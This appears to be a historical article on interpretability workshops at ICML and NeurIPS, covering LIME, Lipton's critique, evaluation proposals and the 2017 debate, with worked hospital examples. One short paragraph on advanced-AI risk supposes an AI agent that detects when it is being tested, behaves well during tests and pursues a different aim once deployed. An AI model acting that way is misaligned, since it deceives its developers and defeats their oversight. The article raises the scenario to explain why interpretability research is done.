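# Interpretability workshops at ICML and NeurIPS, 2016–2026: from human interpretability to mechanistic interpretability

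## What interpretability is, and how a conference workshop comes about

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models reach their outputs. These models are programs that learn from examples, through a training procedure that adjusts their internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and in a large model nobody can simply read them off the weights. Since 2016, interpretability researchers have met at one-day workshops attached to two large conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The early workshops had names such as human interpretability and explainable AI (XAI, often a synonym for interpretability). Workshops on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computation from its weights and activations, began in 2024. Organizers in both periods have given safety as a reason for the work, though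 they have not always meant the same thing by it.

### A hospital's risk model, from outside and from inside

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to return within thirty days of going home. It could use a points list that gives a patient two points for being over 75, three for another hospital stay in the past six months and one for living alone. A nurse then telephones everyone with four points or more. A doctor can work out the score by hand, see why a patient got a call, and object that the list ignores heart failure. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to read directly. This is a matter of degree, since nobody could follow a list with four hundred such lines.

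Suppose the hospital replaces the list with a neural network, which passes several hundred entries from the patient's record through layers of simple arithmetic and returns a risk of 0.7. The network may predict better, but the doctor can't interpret its hundreds of thousands of weights. A common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, produced after training for a model that people cannot read. The usual form is a feature attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A simple way to calculate these scores is to blank out one entry at a time, rerun the network and note how far the risk falls.

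This can go wrong in an instructive way. Let the network's handling of two entries amount to

risk = 0.2 + 0.5 × max(a, b),

where a is 1 if the record lists a recent stay, b is 1 if the record contains a recent discharge letter, and each is 0 otherwise. Our patient has both, so the risk is 0.7. Blank out the stay and the risk remains 0.7, because the letter still counts. Blank out the letter and the same thing happens. Both entries get a score of zero, although together they account for 0.5 of the 0.7. The explanation lacks faithfulness, which is the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model computes. A more careful method averages over the orders in which one could blank out the entries and gives each of them 0.25. That is closer, but it hides the fact that either entry alone would have been enough. Whether any of this helps the doctor is a separate matter, and finding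 out takes a user study, an experiment that measures what people understand or do when they see a model or an explanation.

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation inside the network. A researcher records the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, for many patients, and finds one that is high whenever the record shows a recent stay by either route. She then intervenes by setting that activation to zero, without changing the record, and letting the network finish. If the predicted risk drops to 0.2, she has evidence that the network combines the two entries into something like "was recently in hospital" and uses the result. This also happens after training, so mechanistic work differs from other post-hoc methods partly in how much it aims to explain. In real networks, a single activation seldom holds such a quantity, so the field built tools such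 as circuits and sparse autoencoders. Participants at the first workshops already disagreed about which of these activities should be called interpretability.

### Two meanings of safety

The hospital's network might also make dangerous errors. Patients who die at home are not readmitted, so a network trained only to predict readmission may rate some of the sickest patients as low-risk, and no nurse will call them. A doctor who could see what drives the score might catch the error. Application safety means preventing this kind of harm from models used in medicine, transport, credit, justice and similar settings, whether or not the models are very capable.

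Advanced-AI risk is the risk of harm from highly capable systems that deceive, pursue unintended goals or escape oversight. For example, an AI agent that writes and runs a company's software could detect when its developers are testing it, behave well during the tests, and pursue a different aim once deployed. Its test outputs would be what the developers hoped for, so checking them more closely may not help. Examining the agent's activations might reveal an aim that does not show in its outputs.

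A reader cannot tell from the word "safety" alone which of the two motives an author has in mind, and has to look at the harm the author describes. In the code of ethics in its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) asks researchers to consider whether their technology could "harm, injure or kill people through its direct application, side effects, or potential misuse", and covers discrimination in health care or access to credit under a separate heading. Most of that is application safety. ICML, in its 2026 call for papers, lists interpretability and safety as parts of "trustworthy machine learning" without defining either.

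### The two conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) are annual meetings where machine learning researchers also publish papers, much as researchers in other fields do in journals. NeurIPS began in 1987. Its acronym was NIPS until November 2018, when its board changed the name two weeks before that year's meeting (Synced, *Name Flip-Flop*, 2018).

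ICML and NeurIPS have both grown greatly since 2016. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists attendance of 5,231 in 2016 and about 26,000 registrations in 2025. ICML drew 2,429 people in 2017, and ICML (2026) counted 20,456 in person on the opening day of its Seoul meeting in July 2026, the first ICML for which general registration sold out. NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). Comparisons of workshops across the decade have to allow for this growth, because an audience of the same size is a smaller share of the field in 2026 than in 2016.

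The main track is the core of each conference. Authors submit finished papers, reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them, and the accepted papers are published in the conference proceedings. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions in 2026, and NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025, about a quarter each.

A workshop is smaller and less formal than the main conference. It occupies one room for one day after the conference, and volunteers choose the theme, invite the speakers, issue a call for papers and select from the submissions. In *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, the workshop chairs Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose as discussing work in progress, and say that good workshops have helped to "explicitly contrast competing frameworks" and clarify a subfield's essential questions. A typical day has invited talks, a few short talks chosen from the submitted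 papers, a panel and a poster session.

Until 2017 NIPS also held symposia, and one of the last concerned interpretability. The *NIPS 2017 Call for Post-Conference Symposia & Workshops* (2017) described symposia as having a single broad theme suited to the whole conference audience, with talks on the state of the art from three in the afternoon into the evening. Workshops were to have a more precise topic and a medium-sized audience, and the chairs encouraged controversial issues. An earlier call asked for symposia on "an established topic" and promised space for around 1,200 people. A symposium slot was therefore a sign that the organizers thought a subject had grown too big for a workshop. The *NIPS 2018 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (2018) merged symposia into the workshop program as one-day events that could rely more on invited speakers.

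Workshop papers are usually non-archival, meaning that they do not count as formal publications and authors can submit the same work elsewhere later. Both conferences refuse work that has already appeared in a conference or journal, so a workshop that published proceedings would make its papers ineligible for the main track. ICML exempts papers from "workshops without published proceedings", and NeurIPS permits submission to non-archival workshops alongside the main track. This arrangement brings in early and unfinished work. The organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop wrote in their newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) that they welcome work at any stage because the workshop is non-archival. A workshop paper may appear in the main track a year later, longer and under another title, so anyone counting papers may count the same work twice.

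### How a proposal wins a place

Workshops compete for places at a conference, and the competition has become much harder. NeurIPS received 114 proposals for its 2018 meeting and accepted 39, about one in three (NeurIPS, 2018). For 2026 it received 477, of which 454 were valid, and accepted 102, or 22 percent of the valid ones (NeurIPS, 2026). *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reported 247 proposals for 44 places, up from about 150 proposals the year before. ICML's acceptance rate was therefore 18 percent, lower than the rate for main-track papers.

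A workshop proposal to ICML can be up to two pages long, plus the organizers' details. NeurIPS allows three pages on the workshop and two on its organizers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) lists the required contents: the topic and its importance, the invited speakers and which of them have agreed, an estimate of attendance, an advertisement of at most 140 characters, and an answer to "Why now?" Organizers of a returning workshop must also report how many submissions, accepted papers and attendees the last edition had.

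At NeurIPS, a panel then reviews the proposals. For 2026, the chairs invited 1,021 reviewers and recruited 353, and at least two assessed each proposal on criteria such as originality, likely impact, the quality of organizers and speakers, diversity and logistics. The chairs made the final decisions without adding up scores. They tried to balance research areas, so a proposal's chances depended partly on how many others were on the same subject.

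ICML's procedure in 2026 was more personal. The two workshop chairs, Gergely Neu and Courtney Paquette, used no outside reviewers. One of them read each proposal and rejected any with a visible flaw, such as unconfirmed speakers or an organizing team without clear roles. About 70 remained, and the chairs were confident that all of them would have made great workshops. They grouped these by topic, read them all again and settled the list over several video calls, rejecting around 26 more. They write that some decisions in these calls reflected "our personal taste as scientists". At least 60 proposals, more than one in five of those submitted, had some variation of "agentic AI" in their titles, and only a handful of them were accepted.

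Both conferences introduced a limit of eight organizers per workshop in 2026 and recommend five or six. NeurIPS also bars anyone from appearing on more than two proposals. Under its conflict-of-interest rules, organizers may introduce the day and moderate a panel but may not give a talk at their own workshop, and neither they nor their doctoral students may submit papers to it.

The 2018 NeurIPS criteria show most clearly how much a workshop's topic counts, because NeurIPS published the points. A proposal could earn at most 34, including up to 9 for fit with the conference, potential impact and novelty, up to 14 for the speakers, the organizers and the diversity of both, and up to 8 for leaving room for contributed papers and discussion. ICML used much the same criteria in 2024, when it accepted the first mechanistic interpretability workshop, but didn't state any weights. A proposal therefore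 needed a good subject, but a well-connected team with confirmed speakers had a large advantage over an obscure team with the same idea.

### Reading the records

A workshop leaves behind a list of organizers, a call for papers, a program and sometimes the accepted papers. NeurIPS lets the organizers decide whether to make the papers available. These records are good evidence of who started the workshop, whom they invited, and what kind of work they asked for and accepted, but inferring the organizers' motives from them takes more care.

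The public description of a workshop often began as an application. At NeurIPS in 2018, the abstract in the online schedule came from the application form, and organizers edited the form to change the abstract. People who write for a selection committee stress what committees reward. The 2026 NeurIPS guidance asks proposers to name the risks that may arise if their workshop does not take place now, which encourages them to make it sound urgent. ICML's 2026 call gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to make a proposal stand out and recommended something narrower. An organizer who cared a great deal about advanced-AI risk thus had a reason to put a technical question in the title and leave the risk for later. A workshop's description is best read as what its organizers believed and also thought their colleagues would accept, and the need for acceptance can make the wording more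 or less urgent.

Lists of organizers can also be misleading. In 2018 the NeurIPS chairs sometimes accepted the strongest proposal on a subject and encouraged its team to work with the team behind a close runner-up, so a few lists from that year may combine groups with different aims. Under the 2026 guidance, a recurring workshop should include people who have not organized it before, so new names may reflect that guidance more than any change in the field.

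Attendance figures for individual workshops are mostly missing. Organizers report them to the reviewers of their next proposal, but the conferences' fact sheets give only totals for the whole meeting. The workshop figures that are available usually come from the organizers, who have an interest in reporting high numbers.

A year without a workshop is weak evidence of low interest in the subject. ICML warns that some proposals "follow all guidelines but still get rejected", and it favors first or second editions over long-running series, so a successful workshop may be rejected because it has already run for several years. In 2026, the mechanistic interpretability workshop met at ICML in July. The preliminary list for NeurIPS in December has four workshops with "interpretation" or "interpretability" in their titles, including *Interpretability as a Science* and *Interpretability for Discovery*,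 but none with "mechanistic". It is unclear from the list whether anyone proposed one.

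## The first workshops, 2016–2017, and the dispute over what interpretability means

The first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) took place on 23 June 2016 at Microsoft's offices in New York, during ICML. Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney organized it. Their description in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) gave it a broad scope, covering new kinds of readable model, ways of interpreting black boxes (models whose workings people cannot follow) and visual analytics.

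The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) lists five invited speakers from several fields. Susan Athey is an economist who estimates causal effects. Jacob Feldman is a psychologist who had found that people's difficulty with a concept is proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it. Rich Caruana builds readable models for hospitals, Percy Liang is a computer scientist, and Hanna Wallach uses machine learning to study social questions.

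Two more workshops that day covered related subjects. The *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* invited Chris Olah, later a central figure in mechanistic interpretability, to speak about seeing inside neural networks. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" covered systems that must keep working in unfamiliar conditions and be "beneficial in the long run". Two of its six organizers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. So a researcher who cared mainly about the insides of networks, or about advanced-AI risk, had a more obvious workshop to attend than WHI.

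### LIME, or how to explain any model

In 2016 the usual way to make predictions explainable was to use only models that people can read, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. At WHI, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argued that this restriction sacrifices too much accuracy. A program that judges whether a sentence is favorable has to handle a large vocabulary in which words such as "not" change the meaning of others, and a short list of rules can't do that accurately.

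Ribeiro and colleagues proposed treating the trained model as a function that one can query without examining its internals, and building the explanation separately. A hospital could then replace its model without teaching the staff to read a new kind of explanation, or use the same charts to compare two different models. It could also vary the amount of detail in the explanations. Their paper mentions one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

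Their own method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple model that imitates the complex one only in the neighborhood of a single case:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, Π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model and x is the case to explain. G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums, and g is one member of it. Π_x gives more weight to cases that resemble x. L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on the weighted cases, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that makes the total smallest. According to *MeLIME* (2020), which presents a later variant, the original software uses squared error for L, weights cases by a Gaussian function of distance, and allows at most K inputs in the sum.

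The hospital network from the previous section gives a small example. It combined two entries as risk = 0.2 + 0.5 × max(a, b), where a marks a recent stay and b a recent discharge letter, and our patient had both. LIME makes copies of the patient's record with entries blanked out and runs the network on each copy to get its risk. With two entries there are only four versions. LIME then finds the sum w₀ + w₁a + w₂b with the smallest weighted squared error. If each blanked entry halves a copy's weight, as a Gaussian can when distance is the square root of the number of blanks, that sum is 0.42 + 0.17a + 0.17b.

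| Recent stay (a) | Letter (b) | Network's risk | Weight | Risk from LIME's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The doctor would see a score of 0.17 for the stay and 0.17 for the letter. Blanking out one entry at a time gave each of them zero, and averaging over the orders of blanking gave each 0.25. LIME can produce any score between zero and 0.25. If each blank cuts the weight to a tenth, the scores drop to about 0.05, and if all four copies count equally, they rise to 0.25. The formula doesn't specify how fast the weights should fade, so the analyst has to choose. If she sets K to 1, LIME has to pick one of the two entries arbitrarily, and it reports 0.17 for that entry and nothing for the other.

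LIME does provide a check on its explanations, because L measures how poorly an explanation fits the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing an explanation only when it imitates the model well. They also report that untrained workers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, used LIME's explanations to pick which of two models would work better on new data.

Ribeiro and colleagues' own example has the same problem as the hospital example. They explained how two programs, one of them a neural network, judged the sentence "This is not bad." For the network, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because the favorable verdict depended on the two words together. A reader could easily conclude that the network treats "bad" as a favorable word. They acknowledge that the sum does not model interactions, that explanations of different cases may be inconsistent, and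 that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

By November, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had proposed an alternative in *Nothing Else Matters*. They observed that a weighted sum leaves it unclear which other cases the explanation applies to, and offered if-then rules instead. For our patient, such a rule might be "if the record lists a recent stay, the risk is 0.7, whatever the letter entry says". This rule is accurate and makes clear which cases it covers, but it leaves out that the letter alone would be enough to predict the same risk.

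### Lipton's objection

At the same workshop, Lipton (2016) questioned the term "interpretability" in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which he revised the following year. He observed that authors repeatedly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific" character. His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

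Lipton first asked why people want interpretations. Standard evaluation metrics need only a model's predictions and the correct answers, so people who also want an interpretation must have a goal that those metrics miss. He found five such goals in the literature.

The first is trust, which is unclear. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a good test result should be enough. It might also mean willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If the model errs only where people do, nothing is lost by relying on it, but if it fails on cases people find easy, it still needs a supervisor.

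Some researchers want to learn about causes, and hope that a model's associations, like the one between thalidomide and birth defects, will suggest hypotheses for experiments. Others worry about whether a model will still work under new conditions. Lipton illustrated this with a case from Caruana's work, in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn that treatment.

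A fourth goal is to inform a human decision-maker. Lipton illustrated the need with a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to send a paper and gets only the name of a conference, which she cannot combine with what she knows. The last goal is fairness. Courts were already using predictions of reoffending, and accuracy scores offer little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. Proposed European rules would have let people contest automated decisions, so an explanation would have to contain claims that people could show to be false.

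Lipton then sorted the methods into two groups, according to whether they show how a model works (transparency) or supply other useful information about it after training (post-hoc interpretability). He divided transparency into three properties:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
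- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Post-hoc methods include written explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, similar past cases, and local explanations such as LIME's. They don't require a model to give up accuracy, but their explanations can be plausible and false, especially if designers optimize them to satisfy the people who receive them. Lipton pointed out that humans are interpretable only in this way, since we can't trace the workings of our own brains, and that we sometimes give misleading reasons. For example, critics of hiring and college admissions had shown that praise for "leadership" or "originality" could disguise racial or gender discrimination.

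This sorting undermined the common belief that linear models (weighted sums) are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable. To match a neural network's accuracy, it may also need heavily processed inputs that mean nothing to a reader, and then it isn't decomposable either. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Linear models keep a clear advantage only in algorithmic transparency.

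Lipton asked authors to commit to a specific definition whenever they made a claim about interpretability, but he did not offer one himself. For post-hoc methods, he also asked them to state an objective and show evidence of meeting it. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) classes his position as a kind of idealism, in which people construct interpretability for their own purposes. That description fits his five goals well but algorithmic transparency poorly, because whether a training procedure converges doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

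### Barcelona and the question of evidence

The next meeting was "Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems", on 9 December 2016 at NIPS in Barcelona. Andrew Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands organized it. Their description in the workshop book (NIPS, 2016) put more weight on learning about the world than WHI's had. Their example was a model that predicts crime, whose learned structure might show what drives crime and so lead to better policy.

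The planned program began with Honglak Lee and Finale Doshi-Velez. Caruana then presented generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect or delete each one. In his pneumonia study, such a model revealed surprising patterns that doctors could remove. Such patterns had kept hospitals from deploying more complex models. A second study used thousands of attributes to predict readmission within thirty days. If his accuracy claims hold generally, hospitals with tabular records need LIME less than Ribeiro and colleagues supposed, though their examples were sentences and images.

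In the afternoon, Maya Gupta spoke about models in which increasing a chosen input can move the output in only one direction. For example, a larger floor area should never lower the predicted price of a house. Jonathan Pillow spoke about finding structure in brain scans, and Saleema Amershi about tools that help practitioners improve their data. "An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions", by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, was one of the two best-paper talks. It presented an early form of SHAP, a widely used attribution method that averages each input's effect over the orders in which inputs can be added, as in the 0.25 calculation.

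Doshi-Velez's talk, on joint work with Kim, addressed the same problem as Lipton's paper. She said that asking for interpretability was as vague as asking for "good predictions". Researchers evaluate predictions on specific measures, such as average accuracy, sensitivity or worst-case performance, and she wanted them to be as specific about interpretability. Two months later, Doshi-Velez and Kim published the full argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

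They define interpretability as a system's ability to explain itself to people, or present itself "in understandable terms". This is much looser than Lipton would have liked, and they admit that explanation still lacks a formal definition. Their proposal is mainly about when people need an explanation and how to test one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim note that some systems don't need explaining, such as programs that sort mail by postal code, where mistakes matter little, and aircraft collision avoidance systems, which engineers have studied and tested so well that people trust them. Explanations are needed when the statement of the problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. The hospital that trains its network only on readmissions has an incomplete problem, because it overlooks deaths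 at home. An explanation might reveal this omission, which error bars can't show.

Safety is one of their examples of incompleteness, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail. Their cases, such as a semi-autonomous car, concern application safety. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and others, among works on safety as a design criterion, but they do not discuss systems that deceive or escape oversight.

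For testing, they distinguish three levels of evaluation, which trade directness against cost.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real experts doing a real task. The hospital would give discharge doctors the network's explanations and measure whether the doctors catch more of its mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation from another person helps.

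*Human-grounded* evaluation uses ordinary people on a simplified task. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change. Asking people which explanation they prefer could reward the plausible but misleading explanations that worried Lipton. Forward simulation should expose them, because misled volunteers will predict the wrong output.

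In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, the researcher uses no human subjects and instead optimizes a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this legitimate mainly after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks what they understand. Most work that simply declared rule lists or sparse models interpretable had skipped that step and relied, in their words, on "you'll know it when you see it".

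To connect the levels, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Statistical analysis could then find what makes tasks or methods alike, such as how long the user has to decide. Filling one cell would take an experiment, for example testing whether a decision tree of depth under four helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under thirty. They conceded that the full table would be expensive. They also recommended matching the kind of evidence to the claim, so an author who says that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors or on a task close to their work.

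### Sydney and a formal definition

The second WHI met in Sydney on 10 August 2017, four months before the NIPS symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* and its moderated debate. The ICML (2017) program lists the three founders and Adrian Weller as organizers. Weller also co-organized the next day's edition of "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". The *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) contain nine papers and, unlike those of the first workshop, list no invited speakers.

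The organizers now wanted interpretability itself to become a research topic. Their list of subjects for ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* begins with "Quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability", followed by the psychology of how people learn concepts. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, all at IBM Research, attempted to quantify interpretability in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), the first paper in the proceedings. They classified explanations by who, or what, can use them, and compared this approach with the theory of computation, which classifies a language by the kind of machine needed to recognize it.

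The user is a "target model", written M_T. It can be a person, but also a decision tree, a weighted sum or something with superhuman abilities. A procedure passes information I to the target, which becomes M_T(I) and must remain the same type of model as before. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

e(M_T(I)) ≤ δ × e(M_T),

where e is the expected error on the task. A δ of 1 allows for no improvement, a δ of 0.5 means that the information at least halves the error, and values nearer 0 are better. A second number, γ, does the same for robustness, by comparing how much the error grows on altered test cases before and after the target receives the information.

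In one of their examples, earlier researchers had predicted patients' medical costs with a complex model that used 264 groups of diagnoses and a simple one that used 32. The average error was 96.52% of the average cost for the complex model and 103.64% for the simple one. Adding 19 of the 264 groups to the simple model reduced its error to 95.83%, slightly below the complex model's. Dividing 95.83 by 103.64 gives a δ of 0.925, with a simple model as the target.

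In the other example, the target was a human engineer. Dhurandhar and colleagues derived a list of at most four rules from semiconductor manufacturing data and showed it to him. He saw a problem with some gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80 to 81 percent. Failures fell from 20 to 19 percent, a δ of 0.95. This resembles an application-grounded test, though one engineer with no comparison group is weak evidence that the rule list caused the improvement.

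Dhurandhar and colleagues considered Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper the closest to their own, but objected that it always leaves the final judgment to humans. They argued that human complexity is hard to characterize, so a definition that depends on it is hard to use. They also required an explanation to improve performance at a task, since otherwise "anything that one can elucidate" would count as an explanation of everything else.

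This precise definition is far from the ordinary meaning of interpretability. It allows the procedure to be an oracle that supplies useful information with no complex model behind it, so a colleague who simply gave the hospital better data would count as interpretable. The definition also ranks procedures only for the same target and the same data. Dhurandhar and colleagues give LIME a δ of 0.1, based on how well it found the features that mattered in book reviews, but this does not make LIME nine times as interpretable as the engineer's rules, because the two numbers measure different errors. *TIP* (2017), a longer paper on the framework, discusses how it relates to human interpretability.

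### One model under four proposals

To see the disagreement, suppose the hospital's points list has grown from three lines to four hundred, and an analyst set the points by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum to yes-or-no outcomes. Is this list interpretable? Is the neural network interpretable?

By Lipton's criteria, the list fails simulatability, because no nurse can work through four hundred lines while a patient waits. It passes decomposability as long as each line names something a doctor recognizes, and it passes algorithmic transparency because the behavior of logistic regression is well understood. The network fails all three, partly because of its size. If the whole network were the formula with max(a, b), anyone could work it out in seconds, and it would be easier to simulate than the list.

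Ribeiro and colleagues consider readable models useful only when they have fairly few parts, so for them the list loses its advantage over the network. LIME can explain either one with, say, six entries per patient. Those entries would add up to the list's exact point total if nothing else counted for that patient, but for the network their sum would contain errors like those in the table above.

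Doshi-Velez and Kim's answer depends on the test. If the stand-in is the type of model, and earlier experiments have shown that people understand points lists, the long list passes a functionally-grounded evaluation. It fails if the stand-in is the number of lines. Volunteers in a forward simulation would probably fail or give up. Doctors at work might still do well with the list, though only an experiment could settle this. A doctor who suspects that the list ignores heart failure can search for that line and find it missing.

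The formal framework requires a target. Suppose the target is the original three-line list, and that it misjudges 20 patients in 100. The analyst adds the five most useful lines from the long list, and the errors fall to 18, so the long list has a δ of 18/20, or 0.9. If she finds the same five lines by studying the network, the network also has a δ of 0.9. The framework gives the two models the same score, although they were at opposite ends of Lipton's scale.

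| Test | Four-hundred-line list | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | fails | fails |
| Decomposability | passes | fails |
| Algorithmic transparency | passes | fails |
| Local explanation by LIME | available | available, with larger errors |
| Stand-in: type of model | passes | fails |
| Stand-in: number of inputs | fails | fails |
| Forward simulation by volunteers | probably fails | probably fails |
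| δ for the three-line list | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The most accurate thing to tell the hospital about the network's two entries is that either alone is enough. A points list that adds up separate entries can't use this fact, so the network gets no credit for it under the formal definition with that target. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this, writing that an explanation in terms of interactions between inputs would not count as interpretable for a linear model. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the network without being useful to the target, and someone who wants to audit the network would prefer the faithful explanation even though it gets no credit.

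### A suitcase word

Lipton returned to the subject in 2018 with Steinhardt, who had co-organized the reliability workshops of the previous two years. Their paper for an ICML workshop on debates, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), criticized four habits, including presenting speculation as explanation and using mathematics that impresses without clarifying. Under misuse of language, they listed "suitcase words", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that pack several meanings together, and their first example from machine learning was interpretability. Because the word has several meanings, two papers on interpretability that seem to respond to each other may be about different things.

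Lipton and Steinhardt accepted suitcase words in some contexts. "Artificial intelligence" is a good name for a university department, and by the same reasoning "interpretability" is a reasonable name for a workshop that wants psychologists and economists to attend. The word causes problems when someone uses it in a technical claim. A precise formula doesn't necessarily help, because Lipton and Steinhardt also object to giving a technical meaning to a term with strong everyday connotations. They did not make this point about δ-interpretability, but it is open to the same objection, since a reader who sees the label will think of understanding, which is not part of the inequality.

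Lipton and Steinhardt printed objections from several readers of their drafts. One compared research to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that takes fast, noisy steps and usually reaches a good result sooner than a more careful method, so a field that tolerates sloppy papers might advance faster. Readers also objected that high standards could keep out unusual ideas, and that perhaps some researchers should invent while others tidy up. Lipton and Steinhardt saw some merit in all of these objections. They answered that most of their standards require only a few days of extra experiments and more careful writing, and that an author who cannot share an idea without breaking the standards should share it anyway. The argument about speed seems weakest for definitions, since an author can say which meaning they intend in one sentence.

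Later authors disagreed about whether the field needed more work on definitions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credits Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim with trying to clarify the field's aims, but concentrates on how to do sound experiments, because technical flaws had come to light in several popular methods. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Cynthia Rudin, a leading designer of inherently interpretable models, and her co-authors complained that reviews still failed to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. They found the literature "very difficult to follow (even for us)" because papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

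## The NIPS 2017 debate on whether interpretability is necessary

At the first workshops, researchers argued about what interpretability means. On 7 December 2017, a symposium on interpretability at NIPS in Long Beach, California, included a debate about whether machine learning needs it.

Andrew Wilson and William Herlands, who had helped organize the Barcelona workshop, ran the symposium with Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana. Yosinski had built tools for seeing what the units of an image network respond to, and Simard and Caruana both worked at Microsoft Research. The invited speakers included Bernhard Schölkopf, who studies how to infer causes from data, and Jerry Zhu, who studies how to choose the examples that teach a learner fastest. The symposium's page in the conference program, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed both subjects as related fields, along with safe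 AI, social science and AI ethics.

The proceedings, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list 25 papers on subjects including plant stress, the retina, health insurance claims, Amazon's catalogue and a model that learns when to defer to a human decision-maker. The call for papers had invited arguments both for and against interpretability.

Caruana moderated the first of two panels, *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017), for which NeurIPS also lists Zack Lipton. For the second, the debate, the organizers had promised to choose topics in advance and have both sides argued, with questions after each argument.

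### Who argued what

NeurIPS's official listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), includes neither the motion nor the sides. Yann LeCun, whose name is misspelled in the listing, directed AI research at Facebook and taught at New York University.

A statistician criticized the debate on a blog about three weeks later. He described its question as whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and placed LeCun on the negative side. That is probably close to the motion, but he relied on a Twitter summary, so the exact wording is uncertain. He also counted four speakers, all men. The fourth was probably Kilian Weinberger, a machine-learning researcher at Cornell, who would have spoken with LeCun against Caruana and Simard, but neither the listing nor the proceedings confirms this.

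The same blogger wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had recorded the debate, but a reader posted a link to a video that he believed was the recording. The tweet had given the blogger the impression that LeCun thought drug developers try things and hope that not too many people die. Another reader corrected this, saying LeCun had described trials that go in stages, beginning with animals, and that stop early if too many patients die or if the drug is plainly working. This comment is second-hand evidence of what the speakers said. The evidence for Caruana's side is better, because he made the same case in his own talks and papers before and after the debate.

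### The patients with asthma

Caruana's main example came from a mid-1990s project in which several teams predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Neural networks gave the best predictions. A less accurate program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

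Doctors knew the opposite was true, and that the extra care these patients received explained the pattern. The networks had no readable rules to inspect, but they had learned from the same records. According to the magazine Nautilus, Caruana and his colleagues concluded that the networks had "certainly" learned the same thing. Dmitry Malioutov, a co-founder of WHI, told the magazine that without an interpretable model "you could accidentally kill people."

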